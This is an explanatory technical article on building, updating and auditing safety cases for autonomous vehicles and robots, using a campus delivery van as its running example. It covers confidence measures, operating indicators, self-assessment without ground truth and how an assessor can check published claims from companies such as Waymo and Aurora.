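### Whether to put a number on confidence

The limit of 40 dangerous failures per million demands is a claim about the van. The 95 per cent confidence in that limit is a judgement of how well the argument supports it, and safety specialists disagree about whether such confidence figures mean much.

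Many methods can quantify confidence in a safety case. Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and Subjective Logic all combine the strength of separate items of evidence, and Subjective Logic also keeps uncertainty separate from belief and disbelief. Assurance 2.0 has "confirmation measures", which use subjective probabilities to quantify confidence in the positive side of the case. The simplest figure is the Baconian probability, which counts defeaters. If 12 have been found and 9 resolved, it is written 9|12.

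A Baconian probability gives every defeater the same weight, so a case at 9|12 with fog unresolved may be weaker than one at 6|12 with only trivial doubts left. The score also gets worse when the authors look harder for defeaters. Finding three more that are still unresolved changes 9|12 to 9|15, although the authors now know more about the van.

Methods that use real probabilities have trouble combining them. Suppose the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims in its branch. Its confidence in all four is 81 per cent if the doubts are independent, 80 per cent if they never overlap, and 95 per cent if a single doubt lies behind all of them. With 20 claims, the three figures are 36, 0 and 95 per cent. None of these figures accounts for a hazard that nobody thought of.

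Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single attribute or measurement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates this position.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, many practitioners also doubt that anyone can yet put a reliable absolute figure on confidence in a whole safety case. It cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named each of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory as a way of gaining confidence.

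How much an unreliable score matters depends on how the company uses it. It does little harm if a low score only prompts a review, as in the scheme Abeywickrama and colleagues propose for reopening claims. But a high score is not evidence that the claim is true.

The case for using numbers is stronger when they are used for comparison. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the monitor's real detection rate is 95 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that fog reduces it to 60 per cent. The expected number of undetected failures is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40, or 8.5 per million demands. If the chance of the fog problem is 50 per cent, the figure rises to 22.5. Nobody can say which chance is right, but lowering the detection rate in clear weather from 95 to 93 per cent would add only about two failures per million. The company should therefore test the monitor in fog before doing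 more tests in clear weather.

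## Updating the safety case from operation

Engineers can test the campus van's monitor in fog before launch, but they can't test every condition the van will meet. Data from operation can show where the safety case is wrong, and researchers have developed ways to use it to revise confidence in individual claims. They have demonstrated the most detailed of these methods only where somebody already knew what the vehicle should have detected. That information isn't available for a van in service, and the van's own estimate of its competence is a poor substitute.

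### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed safety cases that engineers keep revising throughout a system's life. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney describes the safety case as an active document that engineers update as they learn more about the hazards and how well their safeguards work.

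Such revision can catch practical drift, in which a company gradually gives up safety margins for better performance. For example, if deliveries keep arriving late, the company might let the van set off from crossings a little sooner, and later relax its fog limit. If nothing then goes wrong for a month, both changes seem justified. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, measure drift by linking operating data to barriers, the safeguards that stand between a cause and an accident.

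Their example is an aircraft that uses camera images to follow the runway's centreline while taxiing. If the runway markings are obscured, a safeguard should disengage the neural network that interprets the images. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so the initial estimate of its reliability is 75 per cent. The operator then lets the network stay in control for longer, and the safeguard falls short of its original requirement in 4 of the next 10 taxi runs. With the distributions that Denney and Pai chose, applying Bayes' rule amounts to adding the counts:

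(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.71

The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises by 49 per cent, from 16 to 24 per million taxi runs. The risk stays in the same category of the risk matrix, so a manager who looks only at the category would miss the increase. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimate reaches 240 per million, 15 times the original, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

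The result depends on what counts as a success. Denney and Pai count the other six runs as successes, but elsewhere in the example they assume that the markings were obscured only four times. In that case, the safeguard failed every time it was needed, and the estimate should be 24/36, or 67 per cent. Similarly, a morning of driving in which a van meets no pedestrians provides no evidence that the van can stop for one.

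### Leading and lagging indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) connects a measurement to a claim through a threshold, such as no more than one emergency stop in 10,000 approaches to a crossing. A breach of the threshold indicates that the claim is false. But a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

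Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions, and they are slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the company's ten vans together approach 7,000 occupied crossings a week. Even if the monitor did nothing, the vans would fail dangerously on only one approach in 10,000, so about half of all weeks would pass without a dangerous failure. The company can therefore learn very little about the monitor from a week without one.

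Leading indicators should warn of trouble before anybody is hurt. Unexpected activations of a fail-safe are one example. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives another, the number of low-confidence classifications. Self-assessment is a convenient source of such counts because each van produces thousands of estimates a day.

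The count of low estimates can change for several reasons. If it doubles in November, the cause may be darker afternoons, a dirty lens or new software. A falling count can also be a bad sign, because a new version of the detector may be more confident without being more accurate. The company should check whether weeks with more low estimates also have more near misses, and replace the indicator if they don't. UL 4600 recommends this kind of comparison and does not accept lagging indicators alone.

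### Decisions on board and revisions of the case

A low competence estimate can make one van stop within a second, whereas revising the safety case takes days or weeks and affects the whole fleet. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, distinguish an inner loop that runs during missions from an outer loop that runs between them.

The loops should stay separate because a van can't extend its own approval, no matter how many times it has crossed safely. Its onboard software can tighten a limit immediately, but a limit should be loosened only after people revise the safety case.

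For the outer loop, Denney and colleagues suggest a simple rule. If an event happened m times in N earlier runs, the company expects about km/N events in the next k runs. It keeps the old rate unless the count exceeds that number, rounded to the nearest whole number. Otherwise it recalculates the rate from all the runs together. Suppose the fleet's record is 30 dangerous failures in 300,000 demands, so the company expects one in the next 10,000, but four occur. The new rate is:

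(30 + 4) / (300,000 + 10,000) ≈ 1.1 in 10,000

The estimated rate rises by only 10 per cent, although failures were four times as frequent as expected. Chance alone would produce four or more failures in about one in 50 such periods, so the company should look for a cause, such as newly laid cobbles, as well as updating the estimate.

When the data cast doubt on one part of the argument, engineers also have to find everything that depends on it. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and estimating in advance the work needed to renew the evidence for each. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a rail project in which software automatically adds new test results to the safety case. An independent authority still assesses each version, focusing on the latest changes.

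### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Heinemann go further and let operating data change a numerical confidence in each claim. They use Subjective Logic, in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports the claim, disbelief is the share against it, and uncertainty is what the evidence leaves open. For r favourable results, s unfavourable results and a constant W, usually 2, the formulas are:

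belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

With no results at all, uncertainty is 1. Herd and Heinemann apply the formulas to a detector that looks for traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In tests before deployment it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106:

belief = 2,334 / 2,442 = 0.9558

disbelief = 106 / 2,442 = 0.0434

uncertainty = 2 / 2,442 = 0.0008

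The uncertainty is low because the test was large, but a large test can still use unrepresentative cones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset.

The belief also nearly equals the share of cones detected, whatever detection rate is required. If each cone were an independent test, these results would mean that a claim to detect at least 90 per cent of cones is almost certainly true and a claim to detect at least 97 per cent is almost certainly false, so a belief of 0.96 fits neither claim. The opinion works better as an estimate of the detection rate than as confidence that the rate is high enough.

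In operation, a monitor examines camera frames in windows of ten. A frame violates the SPI if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If two of the ten frames violate the SPI, the same formulas give the window a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

### Slow rewards and immediate penalties

The software then updates the opinion about the claim in two steps. It first adds the window's results to the existing evidence, as Bayes' rule would. Without the extra uncertainty, ten clean frames raise the belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9560.

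If the window contains violations, a second step moves some of the belief straight to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The operation comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, who studied how defeaters should affect numerical confidence. The transfer is proportional to the evidence of violations. Suppose the share transferred equals the window's disbelief, so that two bad frames in ten move a sixth of the belief:

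| Stage | Belief | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.956 | 0.043 |
| After adding the window's results | 0.955 | 0.044 |
| After the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 |

Under Bayes' rule alone, the update would end at the second row. After the penalty, the belief takes about 890 clean windows to recover, which is five minutes at 30 frames a second.

Herd and Heinemann chose this departure from Bayes' rule deliberately. They regard a violation as a signal for prompt action and a lack of violations as weak evidence that builds up slowly. In their simulated roadworks, where some cones probably hid others, belief fell when the detector missed cones, and belief recovered slowly afterwards.

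However, under the penalty the belief no longer estimates how often the detector works. Suppose one window in ten contains two bad frames, so that 98 per cent of frames pass. A Bayesian estimate would settle near 0.98. With the penalty, each bad window cuts the belief by a sixth, and clean windows restore less and less as evidence accumulates. At 30 frames a second, the belief would fall below 0.01 within an hour.

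A company can respond just as quickly without distorting the estimate. It can keep a Bayesian estimate in the safety case and program the vehicle to slow down after a single violation. It can then base the trigger for slowing down on how much harm a missed cone might do.

Two other features make the belief rise too easily. A frame with no cones counts as a pass, so an hour on a motorway without cones increases the belief that the detector finds them. Successive windows show almost the same scene, because ten frames last only a third of a second. Herd and Heinemann assume that the windows are independent, which makes the uncertainty shrink too fast, and they plan to relax this assumption.

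### Separate estimates for separate situations

A single detection rate also hides where the detector fails. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate opinion for each. They tested an object detector on BDD100K, a set of driving images labelled with objects and weather. The table shows the detector's recall for people, the share of people present that it detected.

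| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The method in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so 5 detections in 22 cases give 6/24, or 0.25. With so few cases, the true recall in fog could be anywhere from about 10 to 44 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the pooled figure, so the company has reason to keep its van out of such fog until it collects more data. The evidence is weaker if several of the 22 people were in the same image.

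CUBICS can also combine the situations, weighted by how often each occurs. The combined recall is again 0.653, but with about 21 times the pooled uncertainty, as if it had been estimated from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from doubt about how common each situation is. The combined recall also depends on the weights. If the campus van did a tenth of its driving in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, its expected recall would be 0.61.

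A vehicle in service may be unable to determine which situation it is in, so CUBICS divides each result between the possible situations. If the vehicle estimates an 80 per cent chance of rain and then misses a pedestrian, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

This fractional update can seriously distort the record of a rare situation. If the weather classifier assigns a 1 per cent chance of fog at dawn to each of the 4,242 clear daytime cases, the fog record gains the equivalent of 42 cases, about 28 of them detections. Its estimated recall rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 even though the estimate has become less accurate.

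Herd and colleagues tested the effect of misjudged context by moving up to half of the clear daytime evidence into other situations. This changed the results for fog at dawn much more than those for snowy nights, for which they had more data. They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence, but the fog results suggest that this is too optimistic for rare situations. A company could protect its records of rare situations by counting only cases where a person or a weather station has confirmed the conditions.

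Old results in CUBICS count as much as new ones, so years of good data can hide a camera's recent deterioration. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test. CUBICS also has no record for situations that nobody defined.

### Working without ground truth

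Both studies rely on ground truth, the correct answers that engineers use to score a detector. Herd and Heinemann's simulator records where every cone is, and the BDD100K images come with labels, but a van on the campus has no ground truth to check its detections against.

In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers would want to monitor the probability that the vehicle fails to detect the pedestrian, but the vehicle cannot measure it directly. The paper suggests proxies such as disagreement within an ensemble, weather, time of day and speed. These show when a detection failure is more likely, but not whether one has happened.

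If a vehicle treated its own detections as the truth, the cone SPI could never register a violation. When the detector missed every cone, the software would find no cones in the frame and count a pass. The update would then raise the belief in the detector while it was failing.

One substitute is to use what the van sees later. As it approaches a crossing, software can check whether the detector missed somebody at 40 metres who was obvious at 10. Suppose there are 1,000 people near crossings, and the van detects 900 of them at 40 metres, 80 only when it is closer, and 20 never. This check gives a recall of 900/980, or 92 per cent, when the true figure is 90 per cent. The two figures are close, but the calculation leaves out the 20 people in the greatest danger. It can also leave out a child who runs off before the van gets near.

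People can label recordings after the trip. The result depends on which recordings the vans upload, and a company may be tempted to choose those with low estimates. Suppose 500 of 10,000 crossings have low estimates and contain 40 misses, while the other 9,500 contain 95. Labelling only the 500 would reveal 40 of the 135 misses and none of the 95 that occurred when estimates were higher. If the company also labelled a random tenth of the 9,500, it would find about nine or ten more misses, and it could multiply that number by ten to estimate the total among the 9,500. Labellers would still overlook some misses, because a pedestrian in a dark coat may be as hard for them to see on the recording as for the detector.

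Disagreement between sensors can reveal misses without any labelling. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, the camera detects 900, the laser scanner 800, and both together 760. The records show 180 people whom only one of the two detected. An engineer might then assume that the sensors fail independently and estimate the total number of people from the overlap:

900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

The two sensors detected 940 different people between them, so this estimate implies that both missed only seven, when in fact both missed 60. The estimate is too low because people who are hard for the camera to detect are often hard for the scanner too. This dependence is also why it is wrong to multiply the failure rates of two channels.

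The cheapest substitute for ground truth is the van's self-assessment. If the detector reports an average probability of 98 per cent that it has found everyone at a crossing, the company could assume that it misses somebody at 2 per cent of crossings. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated in the conditions where the van is driving, and the company needs ground truth to check that. It can still use low probabilities to decide which recordings people should label first, provided that they also label a random sample of the rest.

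Some evidence, such as a bumper sensor signal, a safety driver's takeover or a pedestrian's complaint, doesn't depend on the van detecting anything. These events are rare, but when one happens, the company should check whether the other substitutes gave any warning of it.

### Monitoring the indicators

Because safety performance indicators (SPIs) can fail to detect a problem, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to show when the SPIs or the company's responses to them are inadequate.

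| Warning sign | What it suggests | Example for the campus van |
|---|---|---|
| A loss occurs, but no lower-level SPI was breached beforehand | The SPIs do not give early warning | A van hits a cyclist after a month of normal readings |
| The same SPI is breached again before engineers have analysed the last breach | The safety team is overloaded | Reports of late braking arrive faster than engineers can study them |
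| Engineers can't find the cause of a breach | The vehicle records too little diagnostic data | Nobody can tell why a van stopped late |
| The same breach recurs after a fix | The response was ineffective | A retrained detector still misses people in grey coats |
| Breaches continue under restricted operation | The restriction is too weak | Vans still brake late after the company lowers their speed limit |

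Overload depends on the size of the fleet. If each van breaches an SPI once every 100 days, ten vans produce one breach every ten days, and an engineer who needs a week for each analysis can keep up. A thousand vans would produce ten breaches a day, which is too many for that engineer to analyse.

Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated the meta-SPIs, and they describe the set as incomplete. Meta-SPIs can also miss failures that go unrecorded. If the van drives past a pedestrian without detecting her, and nobody is hurt or complains, every SPI and meta-SPI may stay normal. A fault in the data link can have the same effect, since a van that has stopped sending data reports no breaches. The company should treat missing data as a breach.

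### When to suspend operation

Denney and colleagues would stop operation when the updated accident risk exceeds the approved target. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, the operator can improve the weak safeguards or, in some cases, accept the increase. If accidents become more frequent while every known cause and safeguard performs as expected, Denney and colleagues conclude that the design is incomplete.

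A numerical confidence in the safety case is a less suitable trigger. Diemert warns that people mistake such numbers for failure rates, although a confidence of 0.96 does not mean the system fails 4 times in 100. He also notes that it is unclear whether a change from 0.87 to 0.89 means anything, or how to choose a decision threshold. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid unstable reactions. Waiting is reasonable for scheduling retraining, but after a dangerous failure it would keep the vans on the road while evidence builds.

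Counts of dangerous failures are easier to interpret. Suppose the safety case claims no more than 10 undetected dangerous failures per million demands, and the ten vans together face 1,000 demands a day. They should have at most about one such failure every 100 days. If the claim is true, two or more will occur in only about one ten-day period in 200. But waiting for a second failure risks a second injury. Since suspending the parcel service mostly means late parcels, the company can reasonably stop the vans after the first undetected dangerous failure that it can't explain.

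The safety case should also state what would allow the vans to resume driving. A month without failures provides no evidence if the vans were parked. Showing that the rate is below 10 per million would take about 300,000 demands without a failure, or 300 days of driving by all ten vans with safety drivers on board. The decision to restart will therefore depend mainly on whether engineers have found the cause, can reproduce the failure on a test track, and can show that the repaired van detects it in time.

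## Assessing a safety case that relies on self-assessment

Waymo and Aurora have published accounts of how they build their safety cases, and outside auditors have examined parts of each. Neither account gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for the vehicles' self-assessment, so an outsider can judge the method but not how well the vehicles detect problems. An assessor with access to company records can learn much more, but needs to ask for specific figures and decide beforehand which values would count as failure.

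### What the companies publish

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain how Waymo constructs its safety case. They call their account "a methods paper, not a results paper". The safety case's top claim is that the driverless ride-hailing service poses no unreasonable risk, so the case covers dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance as well as the driving software.

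Waymo sets an acceptance criterion for each of its test methods, then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the vehicles meet it. The worked example is a collision avoidance test, which compares Waymo's cars with a computer model of a driver in conflicts that another road user starts. The test covers only cars in full working order. Waymo's framework also includes degraded performance, but Favarò and colleagues note that criteria for it are harder to set because some system failures have no human equivalent.

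In one of the letters published with Interiano's, Waymo says that its cars request remote advice in ambiguous situations, even when they could proceed with confidence. The number of requests therefore doesn't measure how often the cars estimate their competence to be low.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the vehicle in more detail. Its driverless trucks could launch in steady winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. Software keeps them off routes outside the ODD, and "triggers" detect conditions that no restriction covers. The perception system constantly assesses the range and signal quality of its sensors. If a lens gets dirty, the truck cleans it, and pulls over if cleaning doesn't help. A separate fault management system runs health checks and matches each failure to a predetermined response. Where possible, a truck with a fault stops on a road beside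 the motorway instead of on the shoulder. A remote specialist must then clear the truck before it can return to its route.

Most of these checks concern sensors, faults and weather. A truck could pass all of them and still misjudge a merge.

Less is public about Zoox and Tesla. Schubert and colleagues mention that Zoox has a "robot monitor", which assesses the overall health of the vehicle's hardware and software, and that Waymo applies similar principles. They know of no company that has published how it chooses what to monitor. In its letter to Senator Markey, Tesla describes internal audits of its remote operators but does not answer the questions about how often they intervene, the latency of the data link and which incidents they contributed to. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, was not one of the seven companies Markey questioned, so it has given no comparable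 answers.

A Tesla executive said in Senate testimony that cars using the company's supervised driving system travel 5.1 million miles on average before a major collision (quoted in Republic World, *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China*, 2026). A driver supervises these cars and can correct their mistakes, so the figure doesn't show whether the software would have noticed those mistakes itself.

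| | Waymo | Aurora | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitoring | Waymo defines an ODD for each deployment | Route restrictions, and triggers for unexpected conditions | Not covered in its letter | Not covered in its letter |
| Onboard confidence | Cars ask for advice in ambiguous situations | Checks on sensor range, signal quality and faults | A monitor of overall vehicle health | Cars ask for help; no method described |
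| Fallback | Pulls over after a collision or if the data link is unstable | Slows down or pulls over, off the motorway if possible | Can pull over without a helper | Not covered in its letter |
| Remote help | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice, with direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Detection and false alarm rates | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| Outside audits | Safety case process, remote assistance, work with emergency services | Safety management system, safety case | None named in its letter | Cybersecurity certification only |

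### What the auditors examined

Waymo (2025) announced two audits by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. In the first, the auditors read Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the safety case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. The auditors confirmed that the process meets ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases, and a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The second audit covered the training and working practices of remote helpers and included a site visit of several days.

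An audit of this kind can show that a company has a sound procedure for measuring false alarms, but not that the false alarm rate is low. TÜV SÜD came closer to testing the cars in an earlier review of Waymo's work with emergency services. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), that review included closed-course tests of whether the cars recognise instructions from officers.

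Aurora hired TÜV SÜD in 2024 to audit its safety management system, and in early 2026 hired Edge Case, a safety consultancy, to review the safety case itself. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself, and concluded that hard facts support Aurora's claims. The announcement of the review does not give the size of the sample or list any problems. It discloses that Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, and says that he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports.

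An auditor who checks a random sample of claims can easily miss those that depend on the vehicle's self-assessment. Suppose a safety case has 600 claims, five of which depend on self-assessment, and the auditor checks 30 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is about 23 per cent. The auditor can avoid this problem by examining all five.

An audit also has a limited scope and may not cover later changes. With its second-quarter 2026 results, Aurora (2026) announced second-generation hardware on a new truck. Edge Case did not specify in its announcement which hardware it reviewed, so a customer who buys the new truck should ask whether the review covered that truck's hardware.

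### A robot in a nuclear store

Operators of robots outside road transport often have far less data. Abeywickrama and colleagues' robot for inspecting nuclear stores has no detection rate either, because its runtime monitors are only planned.

Suppose an operator sends such a robot on one inspection a week, and one inspection in 100 would end in a dangerous failure, such as a collision with a waste container. The operator would have to run 2,900 inspections, over about 56 years, to observe the 29 failures needed to support a detection rate of 90 per cent. The assessor will have to rely on staged failures in a mock-up of the store and on simple guards, such as a speed limit low enough that a collision can't damage a container.

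Stopping also has different consequences in a store than on a road. No traffic can hit the robot, but somebody may have to enter a radioactive area to retrieve it. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, observe that behaviour specified as safe under normal conditions may become unsafe in unforeseen ones. The assessor should ask how the operator would recover this robot from the worst place it could stop, and how much radiation the workers would receive.

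### Step 1: find every claim that depends on the estimate

The assessor's first task is to find out where the safety case uses the machine's own estimate of its competence. The documents alone may not show this. At the workshop that Correa-Jullian and colleagues summarise, Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF presented interviews with 36 experts from 18 companies, and listed documentation, communication and argumentation among the pitfalls of safety cases.

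The assessor should therefore also ask engineers for a list of every part of the software that reads the estimate. In the campus van, the software might use the estimate to stop before a crossing, detect an exit from the ODD, call the supervisor, determine when the van may set off again, and select which recordings people label. If the safety case discusses only the first three uses, it contains no argument that the other two are safe.

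A useful check is to assume that the estimate always reads 99.99 per cent and list each claim that would lose its support. The company fails this check if it can't produce the list, or if the estimate is the only evidence for any listed claim.

### Step 2: ask for detection and false alarm rates by situation

Next, the assessor asks how often the monitor detected real failures in time, and how often it raised false alarms, in each situation that the ODD allows. Suppose the campus company supplies these results from trials with a safety driver:

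| Situation | Natural failures | Flagged in time | Lowest plausible detection rate (95% confidence) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 40 | 39 | 89% | 0.8% |
| Rain, night | 15 | 12 | 56% | 2.5% |
| Fog | 5 | 1 | 1% | 12% |

Overall, the monitor flagged 52 of 60 failures (87 per cent). In fog it may detect almost nothing, and it stops the van on about one good approach in eight. The company should claim no risk reduction from the monitor in fog, and either find another safeguard or keep the van indoors.

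Companies may already have data in this form. Waymo told Senator Markey that it tracks requests for remote help by city and time of day to plan staffing.

An answer fails if it gives only one overall rate, takes its rates only from injected faults, or leaves a row blank for a situation in which the vehicle is allowed to drive.

### Step 3: check what the monitor shares with the system it watches

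The assessor then asks the company to list all the sensors, training data, maps, models and simulators that the monitor uses, and to make a second list for the software it checks. Any item that appears on both lists could make the monitor and the software fail together, so the company needs test results showing what happens when that item is wrong.

Aurora says that its redundant backups have "a very small risk" of failing together for the same reason, but gives no figure. Its examples include steering, braking and power, where engineers can separate the parts physically, but physical separation doesn't help when two systems have the same gap in their training images.

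Counting joint failures would reveal such a gap. Suppose the campus company stages 200 approaches in fog with a dummy pedestrian, and the detector misses the dummy on 20 of them. If the monitor misses 5 per cent of the detector's failures in clear weather and does equally well in fog, it should miss about one of the 20. If the monitor misses 14, the clear-weather rate doesn't apply in fog. The company fails this step if it multiplies the two failure rates without counting joint failures, or if it doesn't know what data a supplier used to train either component.

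### Step 4: replay past incidents

The company should run recordings of its own incidents through the current monitor, along with reconstructions of incidents that other companies have reported. For each incident, the assessor asks whether the monitor raised an alarm, whether the alarm came in time, and whether the vehicle's response would have prevented the harm.

All three questions matter. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car stopped and asked a helper whether a school bus had active signals, then passed the bus on the helper's wrong advice. A replay that checked only for an alarm would count this as a success, because the car asked for help.

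The replay should include incidents from after the last fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing Waymo's school bus remedy, because most of the violations came after the company said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since a car gets a citation only if somebody outside the company notices the violation.

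Aurora simulated fatal crashes involving human-driven lorries on its Dallas to Houston route and found that its system would have prevented all 29 that were started by a vehicle it could have been driving. This is evidence about driving ability. To test self-assessment, Aurora would need to replay cases in which its own system made the mistake.

Replay is also valid only up to the point where the monitor would have stopped the vehicle, and engineers need a simulation to see what would have followed. They should also vary each incident, because a monitor tuned on the original recording will probably detect that exact incident. The company fails this test if its current monitor still misses a known type of incident and no other safeguard covers it, or if an alarm leads to the same inadequate response as before.

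### Step 5: test the fallback with the whole fleet

Most fallback tests on a track involve one vehicle, so the assessor should also ask the company to simulate a fallback by its whole fleet at once, using the vehicles' recorded positions in the busiest hour of the past year. The simulation should include remote helpers who are slow or absent and an ambulance that needs to get through, and it should run until the last vehicle has moved.

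Aurora's preference for stopping places off the motorway shows why the number of trucks stopping at once matters. Suppose a storm stops 40 trucks on the same route, and the preferred places within reach hold 25. The other 15 will stop on the shoulder, even though each truck is following a sensible rule. Aurora expected to have hundreds of driverless trucks on the road in 2026.

For remote help, the assessor needs to know the worst-case delay as well as the average. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that May Mobility's data link usually takes 100 to 140 milliseconds in one direction, but 500 at worst. Aurora and Tesla provided neither figure. Waiting for a free helper can take far longer than these data-link delays.

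A company fails this step if it has tested only one vehicle at a time, if it can't state the longest wait for a helper that it has planned for, or if a vehicle is safe only when a helper answers within that time.

### Step 6: find out who can change the thresholds

A monitor with good test results can become a poor one if somebody changes its threshold. Suppose parcels are arriving late, so the campus company lowers the estimate at which the van stops. The false alarm rate falls from 1 to 0.4 per cent, but the detection rate also falls, from 90 to 75 per cent. With the earlier figures, the van makes 60 per cent fewer stops. Harmful events rise from about 20 to 29 per million demands, but people on the road would mainly notice the improved service.

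The assessor should ask for a log of every threshold change in the past year, with the name of the person who approved it and the test results for the new value. The log should also cover settings that the company can send to vehicles without a software release, such as map restrictions.

Quick changes are sometimes necessary. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo tightened its weather controls and changed its maps the same day one of its cars encountered a flooded road. A company can reasonably make such a change before revising the safety case, because it makes the vehicles drive more cautiously. If a change increases risk, the company should revise the safety case first.

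At Aurora, a board of senior leaders reviews every release decision, and each release to public roads needs a completed safety case. Regulators can also require a review. After California approved a larger ODD for Waymo's cars in November 2025, Waymo submitted an updated passenger safety plan to the state's utilities commission. Neither example shows whether a small change to an alarm threshold would reopen the safety case. A company fails this step if an engineer or operations manager can loosen a threshold alone, or if the case still cites detection rates from the old setting.

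### Do safety cases confirm what developers already believe?

An assessor who follows all six steps still depends on evidence that the developer collected. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. As Favarò and colleagues summarise her criticism, developers may build a case after the fact to highlight favourable results, and the tree structure of GSN can encourage this. None of GSN's six core elements represents evidence against a claim.

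Self-assessment is especially vulnerable to this bias. Philip Koopman complains that driverless cars often don't detect that they are in trouble. If he is right, a company's records of requests for help will leave out the worst cases. A team that studies only those records will find many examples of cars asking for help when they needed it, and may overestimate how reliably they do so.

Waymo has tried to counter the bias by writing its safety case as tables, with one column for the limitations of each argument and another for counter-arguments. Authors have to state clear alternatives and explain why they rejected them. They are independent of the teams whose methods they describe, and an internal reviewer also checks for bias.

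These measures should help, particularly the column for limitations. But the counter-argument column, as Favarò and colleagues describe it, records objections that the safety case's authors have already rejected, and it has no obvious place for objections they could not answer. The reviewers the paper describes all work for Waymo, and the later TÜV SÜD audit examined the process.

Aurora reported that its safety case was 97 per cent closed at the end of October 2024, and publicly promised not to launch driverless trucks until it was fully closed. A promise like this makes it harder to launch with known gaps, but it also puts pressure on the people who have to close the last claims, which may well be the hardest. When a requirement fails its test, Aurora's board can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk or accept it. An outsider can't tell how many claims closed because the board accepted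 a risk.

To help detect confirmation bias, an assessor can ask any company which claims it withdrew or weakened in the past year because of new evidence. A fleet that drives millions of miles should produce some surprises, so if the company answers "none", it has probably not been looking for them.

### What confidentiality hides

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their vehicles receive remote help. Waymo also withheld incident logs, internal manuals, the ratio of helpers to vehicles and specific system boundaries, saying competitors could learn from them. May Mobility argued that, without standard definitions, the companies' figures for remote help aren't comparable and could mislead people.

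May Mobility has a point, because one company might count every question a car sends and another only those that a person answers. Since Waymo's cars resolve most questions before an answer arrives, the two counts could differ greatly. This is a reason to agree on definitions, but a company can still publish its own figure and explain what it counts. It could also publish a table like the one in step 2 without revealing its thresholds or how its monitor works.

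Some information reaches the public anyway. Waymo and Zoox don't ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions in their crash reports confidential, and recall reports explain some defects in detail. These sources cover only failures that led to a crash or that somebody noticed. To calculate a detection rate, an outsider would also need to know about the near misses that nobody saw and the alarms that worked.

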